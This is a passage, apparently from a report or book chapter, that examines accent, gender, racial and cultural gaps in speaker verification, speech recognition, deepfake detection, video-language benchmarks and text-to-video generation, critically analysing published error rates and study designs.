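Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. Call centres and smart speakers use it, and in Mexico pensioners can use it to prove by telephone that they are still alive. The user first records a sample, which a neural network converts into a list of numbers that describes the voice. The network does the same for each later attempt. The system then scores how similar the two lists are and accepts the speaker if the score is above a threshold.

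The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold for acceptance lowers the first rate and raises the second.

Many public systems learn from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube. Hutiri and Ding (2022) audited it in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*. The first edition has 153,516 clips of 1,251 people, and the second, which developers use for training, has nearly a million clips of 5,994 people. The names came from VGG Face, a face-recognition dataset that had drawn on the most searched names in an online knowledge base and a film database. Software looked for each celebrity's face in YouTube videos, checked that the lips moved in time with the sound, and kept a clip only if a face-recognition model confirmed who it was, so the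 dataset leaves out the voices of celebrities whose faces the software failed to recognise.

About 64% of the speakers in the first edition of VoxCeleb are American, 17% British and 4% Canadian. The United States has around 4% of the world's people, so its representation ratio is about 15. The second edition is more varied, with 29% Americans, but 61% of its speakers are men. The nationality labels come from Wikipedia and were meant as a rough guide to accent. They are a very rough guide for a country like India, where seven languages each have more than 50 million native speakers.

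Hutiri and Ding tested two models trained on the second edition, using pairs of clips from the first. In the hardest of their three tests, the impostor always had the same sex and nationality as the person being impersonated. That is closer to everyday use than random pairs, since people who share a smart speaker usually share an accent too. They set one threshold for everybody, at the point that minimised this cost over all speakers:

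cost = false rejection rate + 19 × false acceptance rate.

The 19 comes from assuming that one attempt in 20 is genuine and that both errors do equal harm.

### One threshold for two nationalities

The table gives results for the larger of the two models. The error rates are calculated from the costs and ratios that Hutiri and Ding published. They describe the ratios as relative to the overall average, but the ratios match the costs only if US men are the baseline, so the calculation assumes that baseline.

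| Group | Speakers | False acceptance | False rejection | Cost at shared threshold | Cost at group's own best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US men | 431 | 0.11% | 11.0% | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| US women | 368 | 0.22% | 10.2% | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| UK women | 88 | 0.84% | 6.8% | 0.226 | 0.172 |
| Indian men | 15 | 0.71% | 5.5% | 0.190 | 0.144 |
| Indian women | 11 | 1.39% | 13.7% | 0.400 | 0.318 |

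Suppose a bank uses this model with the shared threshold, and in each group customers make 1,000 attempts to access their own accounts and impostors make 10,000. Among US men, the system rejects 110 genuine attempts and accepts 11 impostor attempts. Among Indian men, it rejects 55 genuine attempts and accepts 71 impostor attempts. The service is therefore more convenient but much less secure for Indian men, and a vendor that reported only false rejections could truthfully say that the system worked better for Indian men.

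Both rates changed because Indian men's scores are higher for both genuine and impostor pairs. This is probably because a model trained on few Indian voices treats a shared accent as evidence that two recordings are of the same person.

The last two columns help to show whether a higher cost comes from a badly placed threshold or from a model that can't tell the voices apart. At the shared threshold, the cost for Indian men is 0.060 higher than for US men. When each group has its own best threshold, the difference falls to 0.022, so the shared threshold accounts for nearly two-thirds of the original difference. For Indian women, the difference falls only from 0.270 to 0.196, so no threshold would bring their results close to those of US men.

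Fifteen men and eleven women is a very small sample, though, and choosing the best threshold on the test clips themselves makes results for small groups look better than they are. The thirteen Norwegian men had a cost of 0.398, about as high as the Indian women's, which may be partly due to chance. The result for UK women is based on more speakers. Impostors succeeded against them almost eight times as often as against US men, although most people in both groups presumably speak English as their first language.

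Newer models do far better on VoxCeleb itself. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) cite a system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on VoxCeleb's standard test. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. They also ran 18 public models on 26 test sets. The 14 models whose training data included VoxCeleb had an average equal error rate of 2.24% on VoxCeleb and 16.09% on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese media speech.

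A model trained on CN-Celeb had an equal error rate of 7.47% on CN-Celeb and 8.21% on VoxCeleb. It did much better than models trained on VoxCeleb on Chinese speech, and much worse on VoxCeleb. CN-Celeb's clips may be harder, but that alone can't produce this pattern. The language, the recording conditions or the size of the training sets could each be part of the reason, and Shangguan and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as proof of a cause.

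Even the leading models had equal error rates of 20% to 22% on the accent and dialect tests, so they accepted about one impostor in five and rejected about one genuine user in five. Training on regional speech helped mainly with the same kind of speech. A model trained on 3D-Speaker, a Chinese collection with several dialects, had an error rate of 12.0% on that collection's dialect test but 28.9% on English with accents from around the world.

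### Transcribing speech

Speech recognition converts sound into text. Its standard measure is the word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn the heating down at nine" and the system writes "turn the eating down nine", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. A system that adds many words can exceed 100%.

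Longpre and colleagues found that YouTube is by far the largest source of public speech data. The best-known early test of accents, Tatman's *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017), checked the captions on videos in which people say where they are from and read out a list of words. The speakers were eight men and eight women from each of five places. The error rate was 51% for women and 37% for men. The captions got more than half of the words wrong for Scottish speakers, compared with about a third for Californians.

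These error rates are far higher than a viewer would have encountered in ordinary videos, because the list consisted of words that people pronounce in different ways and the system had no surrounding sentence for context. Tatman suspected that unbalanced training data caused the errors but could not check, because Google's system was proprietary. The link between these errors and YouTube training video is therefore only presumed.

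In a small follow-up experiment, one American woman read the list slowly and clearly in a quiet room, and Tatman made six copies at higher and lower pitches. The captions for all seven versions had nine errors in 434 words, or about 2% (the paper prints .002). Pitch had no significant effect. Some of the improvement may have come from updates to YouTube's system, but clear speech and a quiet room probably helped a lot. A second study of YouTube's captions, Tatman and Kasten's *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (2017), found significant differences between American dialects and between races. Errors were lowest for white speakers and for General American, the accent usually treated as standard.

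YouTube's Spanish captions now show smaller gaps. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, uploaded recordings of 278 people from seven places. The error rate was 16% for Puerto Rico (only five speakers, all women), 20% for Peru, 22% for Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and 24% for Argentina. They give 18% for Mexico, but also 19% for Mexican women and 20% for Mexican men, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

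Even these gaps may be due more to loudness than to dialect. When Jimenez and Kern added loudness to their statistical model, the differences between countries were no longer significant. Perhaps people in some places speak more softly, or some volunteers sat further from the microphone. Also, the Mexican recordings were conference talks, while the others were mostly read sentences.

NVIDIA's model card for Canary-Qwen, a current speech-recognition model, lists 234,500 hours of English training audio, of which 186,500 hours (80%) come from two YouTube collections. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested Canary-Qwen and eight other systems on volunteers reading English sentences aloud. The table compares Canary-Qwen's word error rates with those of Whisper-large-v3, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of transcribed audio that is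 presumed to include YouTube.

| Accent | Canary-Qwen | Whisper-large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Canadian | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| US | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| English | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| Indian | 7.2% | 19.0% |
| African | 8.0% | 13.0% |

Both models have their highest error rates on Indian and African accents, but Canary-Qwen's gaps are small. A model trained mostly on YouTube can evidently avoid a large accent gap, at least when people read aloud.

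Whisper did worse with Indian accents than American ones mostly because it sometimes added words that nobody had said or repeated a phrase, such as "the 1st day of", over and over. Added words came to 9.6% of what Indian speakers said and 1.0% of what Americans said, a difference that accounts for three-quarters of the 11.5-point gap between the two accents. Two smaller versions of Whisper did better with Indian speakers than this one, so upgrading to a larger version may not help every speaker.

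A breakdown by country can also miss the people a system serves worst. In another test by Ginjala and colleagues, US residents all read from the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. Canary-Qwen's error rate was 11.7% for Black speakers and 4.9% for white speakers. This gap of 6.8 percentage points is wider than the model's largest gap between national accents, 4.0 points. All nine systems had their highest error rate for Black speakers.

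Voice assistants that answer questions directly have similar gaps. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 correctly answered 93.8% of questions spoken in a General American voice and 88.1% of the same questions in a Mandarin-accented one. Any connection with video in the training data is again an assumption.

Caption errors can also lower viewers' opinion of a speaker. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, showed 207 Americans short talks with either accurate subtitles or faulty ones from Google Meet. They used generated voices to give the same speaker an American or an Indian accent. Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's rating by about half a point on a five-point scale, and by no more for the Indian accent than for the American one. But a speaker whose accent causes more caption errors will be marked down more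 often.

Lip-reading models transcribe speech from silent video, and researchers have trained them largely on BBC programmes and TED talks. Presenters and conference speakers usually face the camera in good light and speak clearly. An auditor can test a lip-reading model on local clips with the sound removed and calculate the word error rate for each accent, as for a speech recogniser. Running a speech recogniser on the same clips with sound would help show whether the errors come from the accent or the view of the mouth.

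### Detecting deepfakes

A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or altered someone's face or voice. A detector is usually a neural network trained on real and faked clips. It gives each new clip a score and flags those that pass a threshold. It can raise a false alarm on a real video or miss a fake, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, as in speaker verification.

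Researchers collect many of the fakes from video platforms. For *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Cho, Le and colleagues (2023) gathered 2,000 from YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and the Chinese site Bilibili to support research on detection. They labelled the person whose face appeared as Caucasian in 1,463 videos, East Asian in 251 and Black in 58, or about 3% of the total.

The search method explains some of this. Cho and colleagues searched for the word "deepfake" in English, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and kept only videos labelled as fake in their titles. This excluded fakes titled in Spanish, Hindi, Arabic or Swahili, and nearly all those meant to deceive. When a description didn't name the person, they used Amazon's celebrity-recognition software, which may well fail to recognize a provincial politician.

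The collection of 2,000 videos is also less varied than its size suggests. US accounts posted 647 (42.8%) of the 1,510 videos whose uploader's country was known. There were only about 24 of these accounts, and they posted an average of about 27 videos each. Cho and colleagues could identify the software used for 465 videos, and three-quarters of those were made with DeepFaceLab. A detector trained on this collection could learn to spot the traces of one program in a few people's work.

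Cho and colleagues did not run a detector on the videos, so their counts show which groups are scarce, but not how many errors result. Scarcity could lead to missed fakes or false alarms. If most of the fakes in a training set show light-skinned people and the real clips are more mixed, the detector can learn to treat light skin as a sign of fakery and so miss fakes of darker-skinned people. If the real clips also show mostly light-skinned people, the detector may mistake unfamiliar skin texture or lighting for manipulation.

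A fair test therefore needs real and fake clips from every group, with the fakes made by the same programs. Cho and colleagues found that North American and Russian uploaders favoured different commercial deepfake services, so a comparison between fakes found in the two places would not separate the effect of the faces from the effect of the software.

False alarms matter a great deal to fact-checkers because most of the clips people send them may be real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are fake and a detector catches 45 of them. If it wrongly flags 3% of the real clips, it raises about 29 false alarms, and 61% of the clips it flags are fake. If it wrongly flags 12%, it raises 114 false alarms, and only 28% of the clips it flags are fake, even though it catches the same number of fakes.

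### When the recording is the problem

Cheap phones and heavy compression can cause the same detection errors as unfamiliar faces. Many detectors look for small traces of editing, such as a soft edge around a swapped face or skin that is too smooth. Messaging apps shrink files by discarding fine detail, which can include these traces, so a fake that people have forwarded several times may pass as real. Cheap phones often smooth skin to hide noise in dim light, so a real clip can look edited. A detector could therefore do badly in a country where most people use such phones and share video through such apps, even if it had been trained on thousands of local faces.

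A controlled test like the one described in "Finding out what causes an accuracy gap" can show how much of a gap comes from the recording. To compare Germany with Ghana, for example, an auditor could ask volunteers in Germany to film themselves on the phones most common in Ghana and send the clips through the same messaging app. The auditor should put fakes through the same steps, because compression might increase both false alarms and missed fakes.

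Such effects can be large in speech models. In tests by Shangguan and colleagues, the average equal error rate on VoxCeleb rose from 4.7% with three seconds of speech to 31.2% with half a second. On three-second clips from CN-Celeb, it was 15.6%. Most of the models had trained on the kind of speech in VoxCeleb, and the speech in CN-Celeb was mostly unfamiliar to them, yet the error rate was twice as high on the half-second VoxCeleb clips as on the three-second CN-Celeb clips. If an app cut people off early and only its users in one country had poor connections, it could look biased against that country.

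Poor audio can also raise error rates more for some accents than for others. Ginjala and colleagues added noise and gaps to recordings. On clean audio, Canary-Qwen's error rate for the worst accent was twice its rate for the best. Under the heaviest noise, it was about 2.8 times as high. When they inserted a silence a quarter as long as each clip, the smallest version of Whisper made over four times as many errors with African accents as before, while its results for Canadians barely changed.

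In the worst recordings, with 30% of the sound blanked out, the relative gaps between ethnic groups instead narrowed for every system, because all the systems did badly for everyone. A test on either clean studio sound or nearly unusable sound can therefore miss a gap. Auditors should record on the phones, connections and apps that local people use, and report each group's error rate as well as the ratio between groups.

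## Models that answer questions about video or generate it

A list of action classes makes scoring simple because each clip has one correct class. Video-language models write their own answers, so they can describe actions that no list includes. Such a model may describe a clip as "a man bows" even if it cannot distinguish a greeting from an apology or part of a ceremony. A prompt for a text-to-video model has no single right answer. A model prompted to show colleagues greeting each other in Osaka could generate many different clips that a local viewer would accept, and many that the viewer would find odd.

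A test of these models therefore needs questions that depend on local knowledge. Another language model usually grades the answers, and one that is poor at Telugu, for example, could mark correct Telugu answers wrong.

### How researchers build a cultural test

*MINERVA-Cultural*, from Google DeepMind, has 2,400 questions about 540 YouTube videos from 18 locales, each a pairing of a country and a language. India has five (English, Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu). In each locale, local experts divided six subjects (sport, food, festivals, tourism, rituals and education) into categories that people there would recognise. They then checked candidate videos by hand and kept only those that were mostly in the local language and showed authentic local scenes.

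Other local experts wrote questions and answers in that language, along with the reasoning that leads to each answer. Every question had to require cultural understanding, both sound and pictures, and more than one moment of the video. Reviewers from the same locale answered half of the questions without seeing the answers, to find ambiguous ones. A new group of local people then took the whole test. They could search the web but not use a language model, and they scored 95.2%.

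The models score low partly because the questions were written to be hard for them. The researchers taught the question writers what AI models find hard and pointed out drafts that a model could answer from one frame or from general knowledge. A model that gets 45% of such questions right may do much better on the questions people ordinarily ask. Differences between the writing teams could also create gaps between locales. If the Telugu team became better than the British team at writing questions that models get wrong, Telugu scores would be lower for that reason alone. The human scores can't rule this out, since they are above 90% in every locale.

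### Results in 18 locales

The table gives percentage scores, with half credit for partly correct answers. All three models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so these scores may not reflect current accuracy.

| Locale | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL | Local people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Korean | 64.3 | 55.7 | 22.9 | 92.4 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 56.0 | 56.3 | 31.0 | 97.4 |
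| Britain, English | 54.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 94.9 |
| France, French | 52.6 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 94.9 |
| Italy, Italian | 51.5 | 51.2 | 24.7 | 98.2 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 50.0 | 44.3 | 26.1 | 91.1 |
| Germany, German | 48.7 | 48.1 | 22.2 | 90.5 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 47.8 | 43.2 | 23.9 | 98.0 |
| India, English | 47.7 | 45.4 | 24.8 | 95.0 |
| Japan, Japanese | 46.7 | 45.9 | 19.9 | 91.1 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 43.8 | 37.0 | 26.0 | 92.7 |
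| India, Hindi | 41.9 | 39.2 | 23.3 | 98.0 |
| Taiwan, Chinese | 40.0 | 38.5 | 28.9 | 95.9 |
| Thailand, Thai | 39.0 | 38.4 | 17.7 | 95.2 |
| India, Marathi | 38.7 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 97.0 |
| Russia, Russian | 36.2 | 33.7 | 14.6 | 96.6 |
| India, Tamil | 31.6 | 26.4 | 14.0 | 95.2 |
| India, Telugu | 28.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 93.2 |
| All | 45.1 | 42.2 | 21.5 | 95.2 |

*MINERVA-Cultural* presents these results as evidence of a Western and English-language bias, but the table only partly supports this. Gemini's two best locales are South Korea and Indonesia, Egypt is level with Germany, and Russia is near the bottom. A much clearer pattern is that all three models score low in Tamil and Telugu.

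The five Indian locales help to separate language from country. Gemini scored 47.7% on English-language Indian videos, 6.5 points below its British score, but 28.0% on Telugu ones. Each locale has only about 130 questions on about 30 videos. If answers about the same video are moderately correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.3), the margin of error for a difference between two locales is roughly 16 points. The 6.5-point gap could therefore be chance, while the 19.7-point gap between English and Telugu probably isn't. This suggests that language matters more than country here, but doesn't prove it, because the Telugu videos may also show regional food and festivals that the model handles less well.

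Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, but any errors it made probably explain little of the Telugu gap. It also gave the Telugu speakers' own answers 93.2%, so it can evidently identify correct answers in Telugu.

### Seeing, language or knowledge

To find out why models failed, the researchers had a language model break each human explanation into pieces of evidence, five per question on average. It compared these with the tested model's reasoning, classified the first piece that was missing or wrong, supplied a correction, and ran the question again to find later mistakes. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors per 100 questions, counting only errors in answers that received no credit. The last column combines six locales.

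| Kind of error | Britain | Tamil | Six locales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong moment in the video | 27.1 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| Wrong place or object in the picture | 25.2 | 67.2 | 37.5 |
| Wrong detail, or something that wasn't there | 22.4 | 27.2 | 17.7 |
| Faulty reasoning | 21.5 | 15.2 | 25.4 |
| Missing knowledge | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.5 |

By this count, about three-quarters of the errors are perception errors, and almost all of the extra errors in Tamil come from looking at the wrong thing. But no category covers misunderstanding the question or the speech. If a Tamil question asks about a particular lamp and the model misreads the word, it will look at the wrong object, and the mistake will be counted as a perception error. The same happens if the model understands the word but can't recognize such a lamp. *MINERVA-Cultural* acknowledges that perception and culture are hard to separate in its questions.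 The errors in this table are Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and the same model classified them.

Other results from the same test don't resolve this question. Adding the soundtrack raised Gemini's average score by 4.3 points and its score in Taiwan by 8.2. The small average gain could mean that most questions depend little on speech, or that the model uses speech poorly. Letting the model reason for longer raised its average score in six locales from 35.9% to 45.9%, but further reasoning made no difference.

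An auditor could get a clearer picture of why a model fails by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model answers 30% of Tamil questions correctly. Translating the questions and the speech into English raises this to 42%, and adding a written description of the relevant scenes raises it to 80%. Language then accounts for about 12 percentage points of the errors and failure to recognize what is on screen for about 38, which leaves 20 for knowledge and reasoning. The description must include only what is visible, without explaining it, or it will also supply knowledge the model lacks.

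### English questions about 144 countries

*GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) holds language constant by asking every question in English and removing the sound from the clips. It draws on 728 traditions from 144 countries in UNESCO's records of living heritage, which cover crafts, festivals, rituals and performing arts. One is Yuki-tsumugi, a Japanese way of making silk cloth.

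GPT-4o drafted 17,369 questions about photographs of these traditions. Automatic filters and 18 trained annotators from all six of UNESCO's world regions reduced the set to 2,233 questions. Software then turned these into video questions by finding the frame in each tradition's YouTube video that was most like the photograph and cutting a ten-second clip around it. This produced 1,809 video questions covering 139 countries.

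Scores on the image and video questions were highest for Western Europe and North America, Eastern Europe, and Asia and the Pacific, and lowest for sub-Saharan Africa. The largest models with downloadable weights averaged 24.0% for Western Europe and North America and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa. The best model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, averaged 25.4% across all regions. Many of the answers are local terms that a model might know but spell differently, so Schneider and colleagues also marked the image questions with a more lenient judge. This raised scores, but the regional pattern remained.

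The language of the questions can't be the cause of this gap. Part of it seems to be a failure to recognise the place, since naming the country improved the models' answers, especially for the regions where they had done worst. The models must have had some information about these countries that they didn't use when shown only the pictures. Other gaps in knowledge remained. Models could often name the broad region a tradition came from but not its details, and they did better on food than on rituals. Training on images may also have made them lose some knowledge, because they did worse on text-only questions than the language models they were built from.

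The test is itself skewed towards Western Europe and North America, whose 23 countries supply 149 traditions, or more than six each. Its 40 sub-Saharan countries supply 73, or about two each. Recognising a protected craft is also a very different task from recognising a fall in a hospital ward.

### Social norms on television

Recognizing what people are doing isn't always enough to judge whether it is polite. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models' grasp of social norms with 15-second clips from four American television shows, including *Friends* and *Suits*, and four comparable Chinese ones, including *iPartment* and *The Best Partner*. One kind of question gives the model a norm, such as shaking hands when introduced, and asks whether the people in the clip follow or break it. A harder version also asks for evidence from both what they say and how they behave.

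Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted the norms and labels, and three people who had grown up in the relevant culture corrected each draft. They changed 18% to 26% of the entries for each American show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese one. Without this review, the Chinese half would therefore have contained far more errors than the American half. The difference may overstate how much worse Gemini did on the Chinese shows, though. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones, so the Chinese annotators may have rewritten more freely.

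Varimalla and colleagues then tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025 on the 542 items with the most agreement. The models did worse on the Chinese clips, especially at recognising that people were following a norm. The researchers used F1, a score that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms, because plain accuracy would have been misleading. People follow the norm in 83% of the Chinese items and 64% of the American ones, so a model that always answered "follows" would have been more accurate on the Chinese items.

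The models received a transcript of each clip, so errors in recognizing speech are a less likely cause of the gap between the countries. The models had more trouble citing gestures and expressions than words, but that general weakness doesn't explain the gap. Familiarity with *Friends* might explain it. The internet is full of English scripts, summaries and discussions of the show, and a model could use these to answer correctly without understanding the norm.

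### Chinese, American and European culture

*VideoVista-CulturalLingo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses videos from YouTube and two Chinese platforms, Xiaohongshu and BiliBili. The test includes 231 questions on Chinese culture and 200 each on American and European culture. AI models drafted the multiple-choice questions with the help of Wikipedia articles, and two people, at least one of them a native of the culture, checked each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models released in 2024 or early 2025.

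| Model | Chinese | American | European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 48.9 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 45.5 | 55.8 | 59.2 |

All six models did worst on Chinese culture. On average, they scored 7 points lower on Chinese culture than on American, and 8 points lower on American than on European. Few people would conclude from the larger gap that the models are biased against America. The European questions may just be easier than the American ones, and the American ones may be easier than the Chinese ones.

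Comparing models on the same questions is more informative. GPT-4o scored 15 points lower on Chinese culture than on American culture, while Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored only 2 points lower. However, an earlier Qwen model helped write the questions, which may have favoured Qwen2.5-VL.

In one example, most of the models mistook a dish from Jiangxi for stir-fried yellow beef, a better-known dish from neighbouring Hunan, where the cuisine also uses a lot of chilli. The mistake seems to come from a lack of knowledge about the less famous cuisine rather than poor visual recognition. Language may have contributed to the wider gap, since most models' scores differed noticeably between questions in Chinese and in English.

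### Scoring generated video for cultural detail

A text-to-video model can produce a sharp, smooth clip that shows the wrong greeting for a country. *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined video from three models for such mistakes: Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and LTX-2. It used 981 scenes from ten countries, covering greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates. Each scene had a basic prompt, a longer one with detailed descriptions, and one without the country's name, for a total of 2,943 prompts. Veo was expensive to run, so it generated only 288 clips.

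A language model wrote yes-or-no questions about each scene, and a video-language model answered them from the clip. The questions describe what to look for, so that the video-language model needs less cultural knowledge. For example, a question describes how the cloth wraps and the shape of the sleeves instead of asking whether someone is wearing a kimono. The score is the average of three percentages, one each for the people's identity (such as their clothing and appearance), their behaviour and the setting.

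Rani and colleagues also asked 45 people from nine of the countries to rank the three models' clips by cultural faithfulness. The table compares these rankings with CultureScore and with VideoScore, an automatic measure of general video quality.

| Model | VideoScore | CultureScore | Average rank from native raters (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 3.36 | 51.4% | 2.39 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.72 | 56.8% | 1.94 |
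| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.78 | 51.0% | 1.66 |

LTX-2 scored highest on VideoScore, the automatic measure of visual quality, but local raters found it the least faithful. CultureScore ranked Veo last, but the raters ranked it first. Both comparisons rest on little evidence, since the raters saw only 27 scenes, three per country. They were told to ignore visual appeal, but more lifelike clips may still have seemed more faithful to them.

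Of six measures, the behaviour part of CultureScore agreed best with the raters on individual clips, with a correlation of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.045. Holm's method, which corrects for testing several measures, would have required a p-value below 0.0083. The raters judged 84% of the questions about setting to be relevant, but only 69% of those about behaviour. Japanese raters judged just 44% of the behaviour questions relevant.

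Longer prompts helped all three models. LTX-2's score for setting rose from 36.6% to 62.1%, and its score for behaviour rose by 16.7 points. Removing the country's name from the basic prompt lowered LTX-2's average by 6.3 points. The drop was 11.9 points for Iran and 1.6 for Canada, which suggests that when the prompt doesn't name a country, the model's default is closer to Canada than to Iran. On scenes specific to one culture, LTX-2 scored 66.1% for setting with the long prompt and 30.4% with a short prompt that left out the country, but those prompts also differ in length, so the gap can't be attributed to the name alone.

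### Scoring generated landmarks

Liu and Zhang (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, which tested OpenAI's Sora 2 on 500 tourist attractions. For each attraction, annotators chose a typical photograph, GPT-5.1 wrote a detailed description of the scene, and Sora 2 generated a four-second clip from the description. Liu and Zhang then compared five frames from the clip with the photograph.

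One of their measures cuts the photograph into n small patches and the frame into m. A neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers, gᵢ for the photograph and fⱼ for the frame, and the cosine similarity between two lists is higher when the patches look more alike. The score is

½ [(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, fⱼ) + (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(gᵢ, fⱼ)].

The first half finds the best match in the frame for every patch of the photograph, so it drops if the clip leaves out a tower. The second half finds the best match in the photograph for every patch of the frame, so it drops if the clip adds a tower that doesn't exist. Another measure matches fine details such as the pattern of a façade. GPT-5.1 and human annotators also rated the likeness from 0 to 5. The table gives the human ratings.

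| Region | Landmarks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 67 | 3.62 |
| Oceania | 5 | 3.60 |
| Europe | 249 | 3.02 |
| Africa | 8 | 3.00 |
| Asia | 52 | 2.93 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that Sora 2's visual knowledge is relatively uniform across regions. They counted two regions as equivalent if the difference between them was reliably less than one point, which is a generous margin when most ratings fall between 2 and 4. Landmarks in the Americas scored 0.69 points higher than those in Asia (95% interval 0.38 to 0.99). That difference is very unlikely to be chance, yet the two regions narrowly counted as equivalent, which they would not have with a margin of half a point.

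The published comparisons between continents leave out Africa, which has only eight landmarks. With so few, Africa's true average score could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.6. The study shows that Sora 2 was not generally better with Western landmarks, because European landmarks scored about the same as Asian ones, and landmarks in richer countries scored only 0.17 points higher overall than those in poorer countries.

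A landmark's popularity also mattered more than Liu and Zhang suggest. They used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how much training material shows each landmark, and they describe the effect on ratings as close to zero. But the slope of 0.00000539 points is for a single page view, so an extra 100,000 views goes with a rating about half a point higher. The correlation is still weak, at 0.23, so popularity explains only a small part of the variation in ratings.

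### Landmarks compared with everyday behaviour

These two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rani and colleagues found that models get many cultural details wrong, but did not find that these errors occur mainly outside the West. The table gives the scores for behaviour and setting with the longer prompts. Each score is based on roughly 300 questions, so differences of less than about eight points may be due to chance.

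| Country | Behaviour, LTX-2 | Behaviour, Wan 2.2 | Setting, LTX-2 | Setting, Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 55.1 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Canada | 54.1 | 58.8 | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Germany | 53.8 | 51.1 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| China | 46.8 | 54.3 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| India | 46.2 | 49.6 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| Brazil | 46.8 | 46.8 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Chile | 44.5 | 44.9 | 50.6 | 63.8 |
| Poland | 48.6 | 40.2 | 59.8 | 64.3 |
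| Iran | 38.5 | 42.5 | 61.2 | 65.8 |
| South Africa | 34.6 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

Japan and China rank highest for settings, and Canada is among the lowest. Canada ranks second for behaviour in both models, while Iran and South Africa are at or near the bottom.

This may be because tourists from everywhere photograph landmarks and famous scenery, while greetings and family meals appear mostly in video that local people make. A model can learn what a temple looks like even if local people upload very little, but a single photograph can't show the order of movements in a greeting. If a country supplies little video, a model could therefore show its buildings accurately but get its people's behavior wrong. The landmark test would miss this problem because every attraction in it comes from a collection of existing photographs.

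This explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different models and scoring methods. The questions also differ between countries, and a kimono may be easier to check for than a distinctively Canadian item. To test the explanation directly, researchers could have one model generate landmarks and greetings for the same countries, and ask local people to rate every clip on the same scale.

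### Gender, race and age in generated people

Unlike those two studies, *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted which kinds of people models generate by default. It tested seven text-to-video models, most of them from 2024. Some of its 1,086 prompts invite stereotypes, for example by naming an occupation, and others involve decisions such as hiring. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model favours the group, a negative score means it disfavours the group, and 0 means balance. The table covers the prompts that invite stereotypes.

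| Model | Men | White people | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.50 | 0.22 | −0.84 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | −0.88 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0.37 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.31 | 0.49 | −0.74 |
| Nova Reel | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.72 |
| Luma | −0.23 | 0.59 | −0.79 |
| Pika | −0.23 | 0.61 | −0.69 |

The bias against older people is the largest and most consistent. Five of the seven models over-represented men and two over-represented women, but all seven over-represented white people and strongly under-represented older people. This could also affect other models, because some training sets now include generated video. For example, the clips used to train a fall detector might include very few older people, who are the most likely to fall.

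Potter and colleagues also checked whether models changed historical facts for the sake of diversity, for instance by showing America's founding fathers as Black women. Amazon's Nova Reel had one of the lowest scores for favouring white people, but it made this mistake most often. CogVideoX-5B had a slightly lower score and made far fewer of these mistakes, so developers may be able to reduce one problem without accepting the other.

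The direction of racial bias was different in 19 models that answer questions about video. All of them favoured Black candidates over white and Asian ones in decisions such as hiring, and the bias was stronger in larger models. Elobaid's video test consisted only of questions about what people were doing, so it could not have revealed this bias. Neither study compares countries.

### What undisclosed training data leaves open

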